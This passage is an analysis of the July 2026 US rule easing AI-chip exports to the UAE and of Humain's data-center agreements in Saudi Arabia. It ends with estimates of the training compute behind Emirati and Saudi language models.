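All the companies that might own or use the chips at Stargate UAE are on the list, so G42, Oracle or OpenAI could import the hardware without a licence. Anthropic is not on it, although Microsoft already offers Anthropic's models from its UAE data centers. Any company operating in the UAE can apply to be added.

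### If G42 trains its own model

Suppose G42 wants 50,000 GB300s, enough to fill about 100 MW, to train a model in Abu Dhabi. Whether the chips need a licence depends on the ultimate consignee, the party abroad that receives them, and the end user, the party abroad that receives and ultimately uses them. G42 is both, so Nvidia can ship the chips without a licence as long as they arrive before G42's approval expires. G42 doesn't need permission for the size of the order or the model.

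BIS extended the American companies' approval to all their subsidiaries but did not do the same for G42's. Khazna, which builds G42's data centers, is not on the list. That probably doesn't matter if Khazna only supplies the building, power and cooling, but another G42 subsidiary that received the chips or trained models on them might need its own approval.

The separate US rules about dangerous uses and users still apply to companies on the list. According to Covington, chips going to a company headquartered in China still need a licence. A licence is also needed if a supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the chips will train a model for a Chinese company and that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. These rules wouldn't affect an Arabic chatbot that G42 trained for itself, and they don't clearly stop G42 from training an ordinary commercial model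 for a Chinese customer.

The November 2025 approval came with security and reporting requirements, which presumably still apply to the chips G42 imported under it. Chips imported under the July rule have no such licence conditions. G42 could therefore have identical servers in one building under different obligations, though it may treat them all the same for practical reasons.

### If TII or MBZUAI does the same

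Neither TII nor MBZUAI is on the list by name. If either ordered the same 50,000 chips, it would need a licence unless BIS considered it a government agency.

TII has the better case because it is part of the Abu Dhabi government's Advanced Technology Research Council, whereas MBZUAI is a university. But the exclusion of grantees could apply to both, because both depend on government money for research. TII may also not qualify because Abu Dhabi is only one of the UAE's seven emirates, and BIS didn't specify whether "government agencies of the UAE" includes the agencies of a single emirate.

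In their analyses of the rule, the law firms Covington, Morgan Lewis, Steptoe and Skadden (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*) all repeat that state-owned companies, contractors and grantees don't qualify, but none discusses research institutes or universities. An exporter that guessed wrong would break US law, so Nvidia would probably want an answer from BIS before shipping.

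The institutes could apply to BIS to join the list. The rule gives the Commerce Secretary 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, and gives BIS another five days to notify the applicant. The decision would depend on US security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's record and its ability to comply. Thirty days is much shorter than the 170 days G42 waited for its first chips after the November approval, and it is unclear whether BIS, which is understaffed, can meet the deadline.

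Morgan Lewis expects that the security systems some Emirati companies have already built will influence what the US government requires of other applicants. MBZUAI might therefore have to build something like G42's Regulated Technology Environment at a university, where students and visiting researchers come and go. That would be expensive but probably not impossible. MBZUAI could also apply for an ordinary licence on terms like those KAUST, the Saudi university, accepted for its supercomputer.

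A ministry could also buy chips for a national model and ask TII to train it. The ministry would need no licence to receive them, but its approval doesn't cover contractors. If TII's researchers used the machines, a cautious exporter would still want TII approved.

### Whether a cloud customer is an end user

Both institutes could rent computing time from Core42 or Microsoft instead of importing chips. This works without a licence only if a cloud customer doesn't count as an end user of the chips. Egan and colleagues stress that every end user, not just the purchaser, must be on the list, but neither they nor the other three firms discuss cloud customers in the UAE.

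The definition favors the customer, because someone who rents computing time uses the chips but never receives them. Since a 2009 advisory opinion, BIS has also treated renting out computing power as a service, not an export. Under the stricter interpretation, Microsoft would need approval for every Emirati bank or hospital that ran a program on its newest chips, and listing cloud companies would have had little point.

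A developer that reserves a whole cluster for six months is harder to classify. It decides what the chips do and may have its own engineers running them, so it looks much more like a user in the ordinary sense. The government may have listed OpenAI because it saw this problem, since G42 or Oracle will probably own the Stargate chips that OpenAI uses. But OpenAI may just have wanted the option of buying its own chips.

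MBZUAI can probably rent a few hundred chips from Core42 without anyone applying for permission. If it wanted 50,000 for a training run, Core42's lawyers would be wise to ask BIS first. BIS's answer would also affect other customers, because an interpretation that lets MBZUAI rent freely also lets unlisted customers from other countries rent, including some with Chinese parent companies.

| Who receives the chips | Who uses them | Is a licence needed? |
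|---|---|---|
| G42 | G42 | no, until April 6, 2027 |
| G42 | OpenAI | no, until April 6, 2027 |
| Microsoft | Microsoft, to serve ordinary cloud customers | probably not |
| G42 or Microsoft | TII or MBZUAI, renting a whole cluster | unclear |
| TII or MBZUAI | the same institute | yes, unless BIS adds it or treats it as a government agency |
| MGX | anyone | yes, but BIS intends to review the application favorably |

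### MGX's promise of a favorable review

MGX, the investment firm that Sheikh Tahnoun also chairs, is not on the list but has an advantage over other unlisted companies. BIS writes that it "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving MGX for semiconductors and servers going to the UAE. Morgan Lewis points out that this statement appears only in the explanatory text and authorizes no shipments. BIS must still review each application and could drop the policy without amending the regulations.

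As an investment firm, MGX has little use for AI chips itself, but it could own them and lease them out, which would need a licence. It can probably pay for chips without one if a listed company such as G42 or Microsoft receives and uses them, because the chip exception depends only on the recipient and the end users. BIS expressly states that purchasers don't have to be on the list when a shipment uses the STA exception, and the same reasoning should apply to chips. The favorable review is most useful if MGX wants to own a data center's hardware itself, perhaps with a tenant that isn't on the list.

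### What expires in April 2027

G42 and Core42 lose their approved status on April 6, 2027, the date printed in the Federal Register, which is 270 days after the rule took effect. Egan and colleagues give the date as April 10, which is 270 days after the rule was published on July 14.

BIS describes the deadline in two slightly different ways. In the explanatory text, it says the two companies must apply again if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by then. The regulation itself doesn't mention this condition. It says the approval expires unless BIS publishes a notice. So even if G42 had an American owner in March, its approval would be more secure if BIS had also published the notice.

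BIS also did not define a "U.S. company", as Morgan Lewis notes. The term could mean a company registered in the United States, headquartered there, or owned by Americans, and a company can meet one of these tests without meeting the others. The description of the other eight companies as "U.S.-headquartered" suggests the headquarters test. But Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, in Just Security, relay a reported Emirati promise that G42 will be "mostly owned by U.S. investors", which suggests the ownership test.

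The rule doesn't require G42 to return chips or stop using them when its approval expires, so it could keep running any it had imported by April. This gives G42 a good reason to buy early. The approval doesn't cap the number of chips, and in 270 days G42 could take delivery of more than the draft quota would have allowed it in a year, if Nvidia had enough to sell. But chips that arrived before the buildings were ready would lose value in storage.

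After April, G42 would need a licence for each new order, as it did before July, but the American companies and the government would not. At Stargate UAE, where 800 MW will remain to be built after the first phase, the simplest solution would be for Oracle to own the later chips. The campus could then keep growing on schedule, but G42's role would shrink to providing land, buildings and power.

### G42's search for an American owner

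Five days after the rule took effect, the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors. In early September, Bloomberg reported that G42 had held exploratory talks about raising billions of dollars from outside investors. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that G42 was also considering selling a majority stake to American companies, according to AGBI's *AI giants Humain and G42 look to raise outside capital*.

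The alternative was to set up a new entity in the United States, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026), which also relays the Bloomberg report. G42 had made no final decision and declined to comment on confidential discussions. Its American investors already include Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake. As of December 5, 2026, G42 doesn't appear to have announced a sale, a buyer or a new US entity.

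A sale looks unlikely to close in the four months left. Negotiating control of the company would be slow because its chair is the UAE's national security adviser, and the deal would also need government approvals in both countries. BIS seems more likely to grant an extension, perhaps in return for a signed agreement.

How much local control would remain depends on the buyer. If one of the eight listed companies bought a majority of G42, G42 would presumably become a subsidiary and inherit the buyer's approval, which does not expire. That is the safest way to keep receiving chips, but the buyer would decide what G42 trains. Microsoft, for example, might not want to pay for a model that competes with its own or with OpenAI's. An Emirati developer would then get computing time only if the sale contract guaranteed it.

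Selling a majority to several American investment funds would leave more control in Abu Dhabi, because funds that mainly wanted a financial return might let Sheikh Tahnoun and Peng Xiao keep running the company and choosing what it trained. BIS would then have to decide whether a company with American shareholders and Emirati management was American enough, and critics in Congress would have good reason to object.

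A new US entity could range from a company that exists only on paper to a real separation of G42's business. G42 might move its chips and cloud business into the American company and keep its researchers and models in the Emirati one. The researchers would then rent chips from the American company, and BIS would have to decide whether the Emirati G42 was an unapproved end user of chips it once owned.

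The UAE government's own approval has no expiry date, so a ministry could in principle keep buying chips for a national cluster. TNW therefore goes too far when it argues that ownership is attractive because it is the only arrangement that doesn't need renewing. An American owner also wouldn't make access permanent, because BIS issued this rule without a public comment period and could remove a name from the list the same way.

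### The debate over the rule

In Just Security, Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy make the most detailed case against the rule. They argue that the limits Washington imposed through licences on remote use by Chinese customers disappear when a buyer no longer needs a licence. They also expect the theft of model weights to become a bigger danger, because Washington now has less visibility into, and less legal authority over, the data centers where companies store the weights. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had already warned in 2025 against moving American AI to the Gulf.

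Both points hold for chips that arrive after July. The restrictions on military uses remain, but they depend on what a seller knows about a customer, and licence conditions could require much more. G42 still has its voluntary monitoring system and, until April, a strong reason to behave well. The American companies also need no licence for new chips, and they have no deadline. The critics focus on G42, but if American companies import most of the chips, most of the lost licence conditions would have applied to those companies.

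They also complain that Washington got little in return. The UAE made no visible concessions on China or Russia, and its main reported promise was that G42 would become American. The April deadline makes this a better deal than they suggest, because the United States can refuse to renew G42's approval if the promise isn't kept. But the approval for the UAE's armed forces has no deadline, so they can import chips indefinitely unless BIS changes the rule.

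Government staff warned of major security risks before the White House went ahead, according to a Politico report. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, cited the report in an August letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Semafor reported that officials in earlier administrations had worried about the same technology leaking and had resisted years of lobbying from Abu Dhabi.

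Warren's main accusation is corruption. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026), she said that Sheikh Tahnoun had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, and that the president had made $263 million from the deal. She objected to G42's licence-free access and to the favorable treatment promised to MGX. According to The Edge Singapore, she also called on Kessler and Lutnick to explain the decision to her committee. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* counts at least ten policy actions benefiting the UAE since the purchase.

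The timing looks bad, but it doesn't show that the US issued the rule in return for the money. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who had praised G42's monitoring, rejected a similar suggestion at a House hearing in February. He said it assumed that the UAE had obtained technology it couldn't have gotten otherwise, when the administration wanted to export AI chips anyway. That is a reasonable defense of selling chips to the UAE in general, but it is less convincing for MGX, because BIS gave no reason for singling out one investment firm.

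BIS justifies the rule as a whole mostly by pointing to the alliance. It cites the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner, its help during Operation Epic Fury (the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February), its role as a trading hub, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, also links the decision to the UAE's growing importance in American strategy toward Iran. TNW cites a Wall Street Journal report that Sheikh Tahnoun approached the White House directly after the war began.

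Gratitude to an ally has little bearing on who might rent its computers, though it is a normal reason to sell it weapons. BIS's more relevant arguments are that the UAE has become a regional leader in export controls and that BIS keeps an export control officer there to work with local authorities. Both should help catch smuggled chips, but BIS doesn't explain how an officer in the country would find a remote customer using a false identity.

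Helberg had addressed the China question more directly in February, when he told The National (2026) that the UAE worked to resolve Washington's concerns about particular transactions. He said the same concerns applied to most American partners, including Canada. The comparison is partly fair, since Chinese customers can rent chips in many countries, but few of those countries are planning a 5 GW campus.

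Talal Al Kaissi, who negotiated with the Commerce Department for G42 and is now Core42's chief executive, argued that the change would strengthen AI security and called some of the commentary on it "inaccurate" (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). Closer cooperation could improve security if G42 keeps sharing data from its clusters, but the rule doesn't require it to. Al Kaissi's company is also one of the two that benefit from the rule until April.

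Permission to receive chips may also matter less than it did a year ago. Leber and colleagues estimate that, before the war, connecting a 100 MW data center took about 22 months in the UAE, slightly less than in the United States. They then assume a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs excluding computing equipment, and annual war insurance at 0.5% of the investment. Under these fairly mild assumptions, a data center in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States. A hyperscaler with a choice of sites may be less willing to accept the lower return than a state that wants its own AI industry.

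Morgan Lewis expects the rule to become the template if Washington offers similar treatment to other partners. Leber and colleagues think Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states will ask for it. A Saudi version could name Humain alongside the same eight American companies, but for now Humain has to apply for a licence each time.

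## Humain in Saudi Arabia: capacity for xAI, AWS and other US customers

Humain has announced about 1,000 MW of computing for outside customers, nearly all of them American, and about 35 MW for its own cloud. The customers include xAI, AWS and two American start-ups, Luma AI (which makes video-generation models) and Together AI (which rents out computing for open-source models). Nebius, a Dutch AI cloud company, is also a customer. Very little of this capacity is running, and some of the agreements are preliminary.

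| User | Capacity | Chips | Announced | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 500 MW or more | Nvidia | November 2025 | no site or construction announced |
| Together AI | 250 MW | several kinds | August 2026 | agreed, still to be built |
| Luma AI | 100 MW | AMD | November 2025 | contracted; Humain has some AMD systems running |
| AWS | up to 50 MW | Nvidia and Amazon's Trainium | November 2025 | due by 2028 |
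| Nebius | up to 50 MW | unknown | October 2026 | preliminary agreement; construction has begun |
| Unnamed US customer | 50 MW | Nvidia Vera Rubin | October 2026 | awaiting a final agreement; due June 2027 |
| Humain's own cloud | 35 MW | Nvidia | August 2026 | 1.1 MW running in September |

### xAI's 500 MW

Elon Musk announced the largest agreement at a US–Saudi investment forum in Washington. Under it, xAI would develop a 500 MW data center with Humain, using Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI to Build 500 Megawatt Data Center in Saudi Arabia* (2025). Musk said the first phase would be 50 MW, according to Argaam's *xAI, NVIDIA, HUMAIN to build 500-MW data center in Saudi Arabia* (2025).

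That first phase probably consists of the 18,000 GB300s in Humain's first Nvidia order. In *HUMAIN expands strategic partnership with NVIDIA*, Humain described xAI as its partner in launching those chips, which would help train future versions of xAI's Grok model. The power figures also fit, since 18,000 chips need about 51 MW at Just Security's ratio of 35,000 chips per 100 MW.

Nvidia first described the order in May 2025, in an announcement that also covered infrastructure for "sovereign AI models", according to EconoTimes. The term usually means models that a country controls itself. Six months later, before Humain had received any of the chips, it was planning to use the cluster for Grok. Humain may have kept part of the cluster for itself, but it did not mention this in its announcement.

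The project's status is unclear. A few days after the announcement, Oladimeji (2025) reported in *xAI and Humain to Build 500MW Saudi Arabia Data Center* that the companies had not revealed a location. As of December 5, 2026, they don't appear to have named one or announced the start of construction.

xAI's circumstances have also changed. It merged with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, in February 2026, according to the investor Tunguz. SpaceX now plans to spend more than $74 billion on two AI campuses in the United States, according to Sean (2026), in *SpaceX pledges $74B for two AI campuses*. The one in Arizona would have 6 GW, 12 times the size of the Saudi site. Both campuses face public votes on December 9, and a defeat in either could make Saudi Arabia more attractive. Otherwise, a company building that much at home has less need for 500 MW abroad. The 50 MW first phase is a safer guide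 to what xAI will use in the next year or two than the headline figure.

### Amazon's AI Zone

Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership with NVIDIA AI infrastructure* (2025) announced up to 150,000 AI chips for a Riyadh facility called an AI Zone, including Nvidia GB300s and Amazon's own Trainium chips. At 2 kW per chip, 150,000 chips would need 300 MW. In August 2026, AWS and Humain gave a much lower figure of up to 50 MW, which AWS will make available in the zone by 2028, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026).

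Fifty megawatts would power about 25,000 Blackwell chips, a sixth of the original number. AWS may still intend to install the remaining chips later, since Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, had called the zone the start of a "multi-gigawatt journey". But no capacity beyond 50 MW now has a date.

Humain and Amazon gave different accounts of who would operate the chips. Humain wrote that AWS would "deploy and manage" them, while Amazon wrote that the two companies would do so together. Humain will also resell AWS services, including access to models from several developers through Amazon's Bedrock platform. Amazon expects the zone to serve both Saudi Arabia's "national AI needs" and customers abroad, but has not published how much capacity is for each.

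AWS is opening its own cloud region in Saudi Arabia, due in December 2026, which doesn't count toward Humain's capacity. Microsoft planned to open a Saudi region in November. As in the UAE, the American companies will decide how much computing local developers can rent in these regions.

### The AMD venture and two start-ups

Humain has also bought heavily from Nvidia's competitors. In 2025 it agreed to install 500 MW of AMD chips within five years, a deal worth $10 billion, and 200 MW of Qualcomm chips starting in 2026, according to Fortune. It also partnered with Groq, an AI chip start-up.

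The AMD deal grew in November 2025, when AMD, Cisco and Humain announced a joint venture to build up to 1 GW of data-center capacity by 2030. AMD and Cisco are the venture's exclusive technology suppliers and also investors (AMD, 2025). They hold minority stakes, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Humain Unveils Major Data Center Venture With Tech Giants AMD And Cisco*.

Amin said Luma AI had contracted for all of the venture's first 100 MW data center, according to Reuters' *AMD, Cisco and Saudi's Humain launch AI joint venture* (2025). The data center therefore had no capacity left for Saudi developers when the partners announced the venture, unless Luma gave some up.

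By the end of August 2026, Humain was running AMD's MI355X chips in Saudi Arabia for customers, according to AMD (2026). The venture plans another 250 MW with AMD's newer MI400 series. Fierce Network's *HUMAIN taps AMD, Cisco and Together AI* reports that this capacity should start operating in the second half of 2027. That would leave 650 MW of the planned gigawatt for later.

On the same day, Together AI and Humain announced a new 250 MW data center. It is probably separate from the AMD venture's next phase, which is the same size, although some capacity could belong to both. Fierce Network treats them as separate projects and describes the Together AI agreement as using Humain's "multi-chip" infrastructure, whereas the venture uses AMD chips.

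Together AI will use Humain's chips and roughly triple its data-center capacity, according to Techstrong IT. Together AI, which has more than a million developers as customers, finds the users for Humain's hardware. Some of those users could be Saudi, but they would have to compete for the chips with Together AI's customers in other countries.

Together AI's chief executive, Vipul Prakash, has said that local opposition and moratoriums make it difficult to expand in the United States. The Washington Examiner's *American AI startup to set up camp in Saudi Arabia* (2026) presents the deal as a way around that opposition. Both sides of the deal have Saudi funding. The investment arm of the state oil company Aramco led an $800 million funding round for Together AI in July 2026, a month before the announcement, according to Middle East AI News.

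### Who gets the 84 MW of new Nvidia capacity

Humain's October 2026 Nvidia expansion is its best-documented agreement, because The National reported how the capacity would be divided. EconoTimes, citing that report, gives the following phases for the 84 MW and roughly 27,000 GPUs.

| Part of the expansion | Power | GPUs | User | Due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell (B300) | 14 MW | about 6,000 | probably Humain's cloud | from late 2026 |
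| Vera Rubin, first part | 50 MW | about 15,000 | unnamed US customer | June 2027 |
| Vera Rubin, second part | 20 MW | about 6,000 | Humain's cloud | July or August 2027 |

The last two GPU figures come from dividing the 21,000 Rubin GPUs in proportion to power. After the American customer's 50 MW, Humain has 34 MW and about 12,000 GPUs. That is more than the 11,000 it would get if all 27,000 GPUs were divided by power, because it probably has most of the Blackwells, which use less power each.

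EconoTimes doesn't identify a user for the 14 MW of Blackwells, but Humain had already announced in late summer that it planned to expand its cloud to 35.1 MW by 2027, according to Ismail, and 1.1 MW was already running. Adding the 14 MW and the 20 MW gives exactly 35.1 MW, so Humain had almost certainly planned all 34 MW for its cloud before October. Humain did not make clear whether the 84 MW was in addition to its earlier targets, but at least 34 MW of it was apparently not new.

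The 50 MW for the American customer may not be new either. xAI's first phase was 50 MW, and AWS's part of the AI Zone is up to 50 MW. If the unnamed customer is xAI or AWS, the October plan is a step toward an agreement Humain had already announced. The customer could also be a company not yet publicly named. Both Rubin projects still need final agreements, so Humain's own 20 MW is no more certain than the customer's 50 MW.

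Most of the cloud's first customers are not training large models. The Saudi Ministry of Commerce uses it for regulatory inspections, commercial fraud detection and business registration, according to Middle East AI News. Humain also offers the cloud for developing and customizing models. It reported in September that customers were using more than 90% of the cluster, though a 1.1 MW cluster is easier to fill than a 35 MW one.

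### DataVolt and the Red Sea campus

DataVolt is a Saudi data-center developer that wants to sell computing to customers abroad, according to *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM* (Martin, 2026). Its main site is Oxagon, an industrial city on the Red Sea coast within Neom, the kingdom's $500 billion development project. Humain has joined DataVolt there to develop the first 100 MW.

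Nebius would take up to 50 MW, half of that initial capacity, according to Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus*. Nebius is the campus's first named customer. The other half could go to Saudi customers, since the partners intend to serve both domestic and international ones, but they have not reserved it for anyone.

DataVolt's Oxagon campus is well behind its original schedule. In February 2025, DataVolt planned to have a 1.5 GW first phase operating by 2028. By September 2026, 1.5 GW was the size of the whole campus, the first phase had shrunk to 360 MW, and only the initial 100 MW was due in 2028, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) gives a slightly earlier opening date for the first part, the fourth quarter of 2027.

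Humain is also seeking a contractor for a 100 MW data center in Riyadh, with an option to double it. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) estimates the contract at $1 billion. The building may be for one of the customers in the table, so adding it to their total could count the same capacity twice.

### The agreements against the targets

The outside customers' agreements total 1 GW if each customer takes its maximum. That is just over half of the 1.9 GW that Humain was targeting for 2030 in September 2026. In November, Humain raised its 2030 target to 3 GW, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). The agreements cover a third of the new target and about a sixth of the 6 GW that Humain wants by 2034.

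The total is probably too high. It falls to 550 MW if we count only the 50 MW first phase for xAI. If xAI or AWS is also the unnamed customer, it falls to 500 MW, half of which is for Together AI.

Adding the chip suppliers' plans to the customers' would greatly inflate the total, because much of the capacity would be counted twice. Luma's 100 MW is part of AMD's 1 GW, and xAI's data center would use Nvidia chips. AMD's 1 GW, Nvidia's original 500 MW and Qualcomm's 200 MW add up to 1.7 GW, close to the earlier target for 2030, but these figures describe what Humain might buy, and it earns no rent from supplier agreements.

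Total Saudi data center capacity grew from 68 MW in 2021 to 467 MW in early 2026, according to Hancock, so the country added about 400 MW in roughly five years. To reach 1.9 GW by 2030, Humain alone would have to build nearly five times that much in about four years, and reaching 3 GW would take more than seven times as much. The pace could rise sharply because AI campuses are larger than ordinary data centers, but Humain's record gives little reason to expect it to meet either target.

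Humain's Riyadh and Dammam data centers were due to open in the second quarter of 2026 with up to 100 MW each, according to Bloomberg Law's *Saudi’s Humain to Open Data Centers With US Chips in 2026* (2025). Its Nvidia cloud had 1.1 MW in September, not counting the AMD systems. A data center can open well before all its chips are installed. Humain told Bloomberg that the Iran war had not delayed its long-term timetable.

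### Why Humain rents out most of its capacity

PIF, the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, paid for most of Humain's early growth and now wants its companies to rely less on state money. Kurt Davis Jr, a consultant at Alvarez & Marsal, told Hancock that Humain's planned stock-market listing was as much about funding discipline as about making money. He also said the timing was a problem because public investors in a 2029 listing would be buying shares in the middle of construction, with most of the spending still to come.

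Capacity of 1.9 GW would cost about $72 billion, and 3 GW about $114 billion, at Epoch AI's estimate of $37.9 billion per gigawatt for Stargate UAE. Both amounts are far more than Humain has raised.

| Source of money | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction that gave Aramco 49% of Humain | $2.6 billion | recently completed |
| Fund for new Saudi data centers | $2.5 billion | Humain is seeking investors |
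| Loans from the National Infrastructure Fund | $0.7 billion | signed in November 2026 |

Together these total $5.8 billion, enough for about 150 MW. PIF can still contribute, and suppliers and tenants may pay for some of the equipment, but Humain will have to borrow much of the rest.

Humain prefers large customers who commit before a building exists, partly because signed tenants make borrowing easier. A Saudi research group that needs 5 MW for three months may be more useful to the country's AI industry, but its contract won't help finance a 100 MW building.

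The November loan for 25 MW of chips would cover only about half their cost, so the rest has to come from elsewhere. Nexithon Technologies puts the loan at $293 million, while the chips would cost $500 million to $600 million at CSIS's estimate of $20 million to $24 million per megawatt. The November loan for grid connections is larger, at $373 million, which Nexithon Technologies interprets as a bet that power will become scarcer than chips. Borrowing for grid connections is also a sensible hedge against US export policy, because a substation keeps its value if chips arrive late, and Humain could lease a site with power to an American company that has its own licence.

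Humain is also using investment to attract tenants. It plans a venture capital fund of at least $10 billion, which Amin said would invest only in companies that agree to do some of their computing in Saudi Arabia or employ people there. Aramco has already invested in Together AI, one of Humain's largest tenants. Such investments can be sound, but rent from a company with Saudi funding is weaker evidence of demand than rent from a company that chose Saudi Arabia without it.

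Aramco's stake does little to reduce Humain's dependence on the state, because it only moves part of the financial burden from PIF to another arm of the government. Outside investors and paying tenants would reduce the burden on the state as a whole.

### Chips still come by licence

The July 2026 rule doesn't cover Saudi Arabia, so American tenants there need export licences just as Humain does. AWS and xAI could install chips in Abu Dhabi without a licence, but not in Riyadh. That puts Humain at a disadvantage when it competes with G42 for American customers, at least until Washington offers Saudi Arabia a similar exemption.

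The agreements require far more chips than the US government is known to have approved. Filling 1,000 MW would take about 500,000 Blackwell GPUs, or 300,000 Rubin GPUs at the power per chip in Humain's 2027 plan. In November 2025, the US government approved the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s for Humain. Humain's customers don't all have to rely on that approval, because AWS or xAI could apply for their own licences, as Microsoft did in the UAE. If they did, and the US government approved American users first, as it had in Abu Dhabi, their data halls could fill with chips before Humain's.

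It is also unclear whether AMD chips count toward Humain's allowance. The Commerce Department set the limit in Nvidia-chip equivalents, which could cover other makers' products. If it does, each AMD chip that Humain installs for Luma AI would reduce what it could buy from Nvidia for its own cloud. The department may instead have licensed AMD's chips separately.

Uncertainty over Saudi access to American chips held up the xAI agreement before the November approval, according to a New York Times report cited in Capital Brief's *Musk’s xAI to build 500MW data centre in Saudi data with Nvidia*. Some of the underlying concerns remain. Fortune noted in November 2025 that Saudi Arabia has agreements with China on transferring defense technology, and that Aramco had been open about using models from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. Aramco has since become Humain's second-largest owner. Officials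 in Washington could ask about Aramco's use of Chinese models when Humain next applies for American chips, although running those models on the company's own computers doesn't give China access to the chips.

Mohammed Soliman, now at the advisory firm McLarty Associates, told Hancock that outside investors would help Humain prepare for an arrangement with Washington like G42's. American shareholders could make Humain easier to trust. So far, its largest new shareholder is Aramco, another Saudi state company, whose 49% stake adds no American ownership.

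### What is left for Humain's own models

The only capacity Humain has clearly set aside for itself is its cloud's 35 MW, about 3% of the total in the table. Under the 2025 draft quota, G42 would have received 20% of the UAE's chips. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the first comes from a company's sales and the second from a government negotiation, but they suggest that Humain has so far reserved a smaller share for itself than Washington was once prepared to give G42.

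Even the 35 MW isn't all available for training, because ministries and companies rent the cloud. Humain's researchers would have to share it with them or displace them. Under the Together AI agreement, the partners expect more than $5 billion in gross revenue in the first year from 250 MW, or about $20 million per megawatt. At that rate, taking 20 MW away from customers for three months to train a model would cost roughly $100 million in lost revenue. This is probably an overestimate, since the $5 billion is a projection that includes Together AI's services, but Humain's managers would still have to justify the lost revenue to investors before a listing.

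Humain has found cheaper ways to work on models. It planned to train HUMAIN Chat with the help of Nvidia's openly available Nemotron models, and AWS agreed to work with it on ALLaM, the model behind the chatbot. Mistral (2026), a French AI developer, announced another collaboration with Humain in August, on AI for Saudi Arabia and the wider region. Adapting another developer's model takes much less computing than training one from scratch, but it leaves Humain dependent on what its partners choose to release.

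xAI's agreement creates competition in Humain's home market too, because it includes making Grok available across Saudi Arabia. If ministries and companies find that Grok handles Arabic well enough, Humain will have a harder time justifying a large training run of its own. It could still have political reasons to do one, such as keeping control over how a national model treats religion or sensitive history.

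More capacity could become available for local use. Humain has not named users for most of the 3 GW it wants by 2030, and half of Oxagon's first 100 MW has no announced customer. PIF or the government could pay Humain to reserve some of this capacity for Saudi researchers. Without such a contract, Humain has reason to rent it to whoever pays most, because it needs income.

Humain could also train models in the United States. In November 2025 it announced plans for an American campus with Global AI, a US infrastructure company, and listed large-scale model training among its uses. Chips installed there need no export licence, so Humain wouldn't have to wait for the Commerce Department. But it also intends to offer the campus to businesses, public agencies and other developers of frontier models, so its own researchers would again be competing with paying customers.

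## What local developers have trained so far, and on whose machines

Emirati and Saudi institutions were training their own language models well before anyone announced a gigawatt campus. Their largest documented run used about 6 × 10^24 operations, roughly a sixteenth of the 10^26 in a frontier-scale run. American companies operated the machines for every large run where the operator is known.

### How to estimate the size of a run

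A language model consists of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model multiplies each parameter by another number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. Training then works backwards through the model to find out how much each parameter contributed to the error. That takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations. The total is therefore:

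operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The largest documented run produced K2-V2, a model with 70 billion parameters from the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), which belongs to the Abu Dhabi university MBZUAI. Its technical report, *K2-V2* (2025), gives 12.25 trillion tokens for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns most of what it knows:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (12.25 × 10^12) ≈ 5.1 × 10^24

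The team then trained the model on another 2.7 trillion tokens of more specialized text and longer documents, a stage called mid-training. This added 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, for a total of 6.3 × 10^24.

The rule leaves out the computation a model uses to compare each token with the tokens before it, which grows with the length of the document. K2-V2's last stage used passages of up to 524,288 tokens, so counting these comparisons could raise the total by up to a sixth. The rule also leaves out pilot experiments and any work the team discarded after a failure. But these corrections are small next to a sixteenfold gap.

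For mixture-of-experts models, the formula counts only the parameters used for each token. These models divide most of their parameters into groups, or "experts", and use only a few groups per token. The largest model in IFM's newest family, K2-Horizon, has about 375 billion parameters but uses only 23.6 billion for each token, so entering the full count would overstate the training compute by a factor of about sixteen.

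Every model in this table started from scratch, with no other developer's parameters. The token counts for the K2 models include mid-training.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Operations | Share of 10^26 | Chips and operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-180B (TII, 2023) | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 | 3.8% | up to 4,096 A100s, run by AWS |
| Falcon2-11B (TII, 2024) | 11 billion | 5 trillion | 3.3 × 10^23 | 0.3% | – |
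| ALLaM 7B (Saudi Arabia, 2024) | 7 billion | over 3 trillion | at least 1.3 × 10^23 | 0.1% | – |
| K2-V2 (MBZUAI, 2025) | 70 billion | 15.0 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 6.3% | about 3,200 H200s, operator not named |
| Jais 2 70B (MBZUAI, G42 and Cerebras) | 70 billion | 2.2 trillion | 9 × 10^23 | 0.9% | up to 64 CS-2 systems, run by Cerebras |
| K2-Horizon 375B (MBZUAI, 2026) | 23.6 billion | 17.0 trillion | 2.4 × 10^24 | 2.4% | H200s, operator not named |
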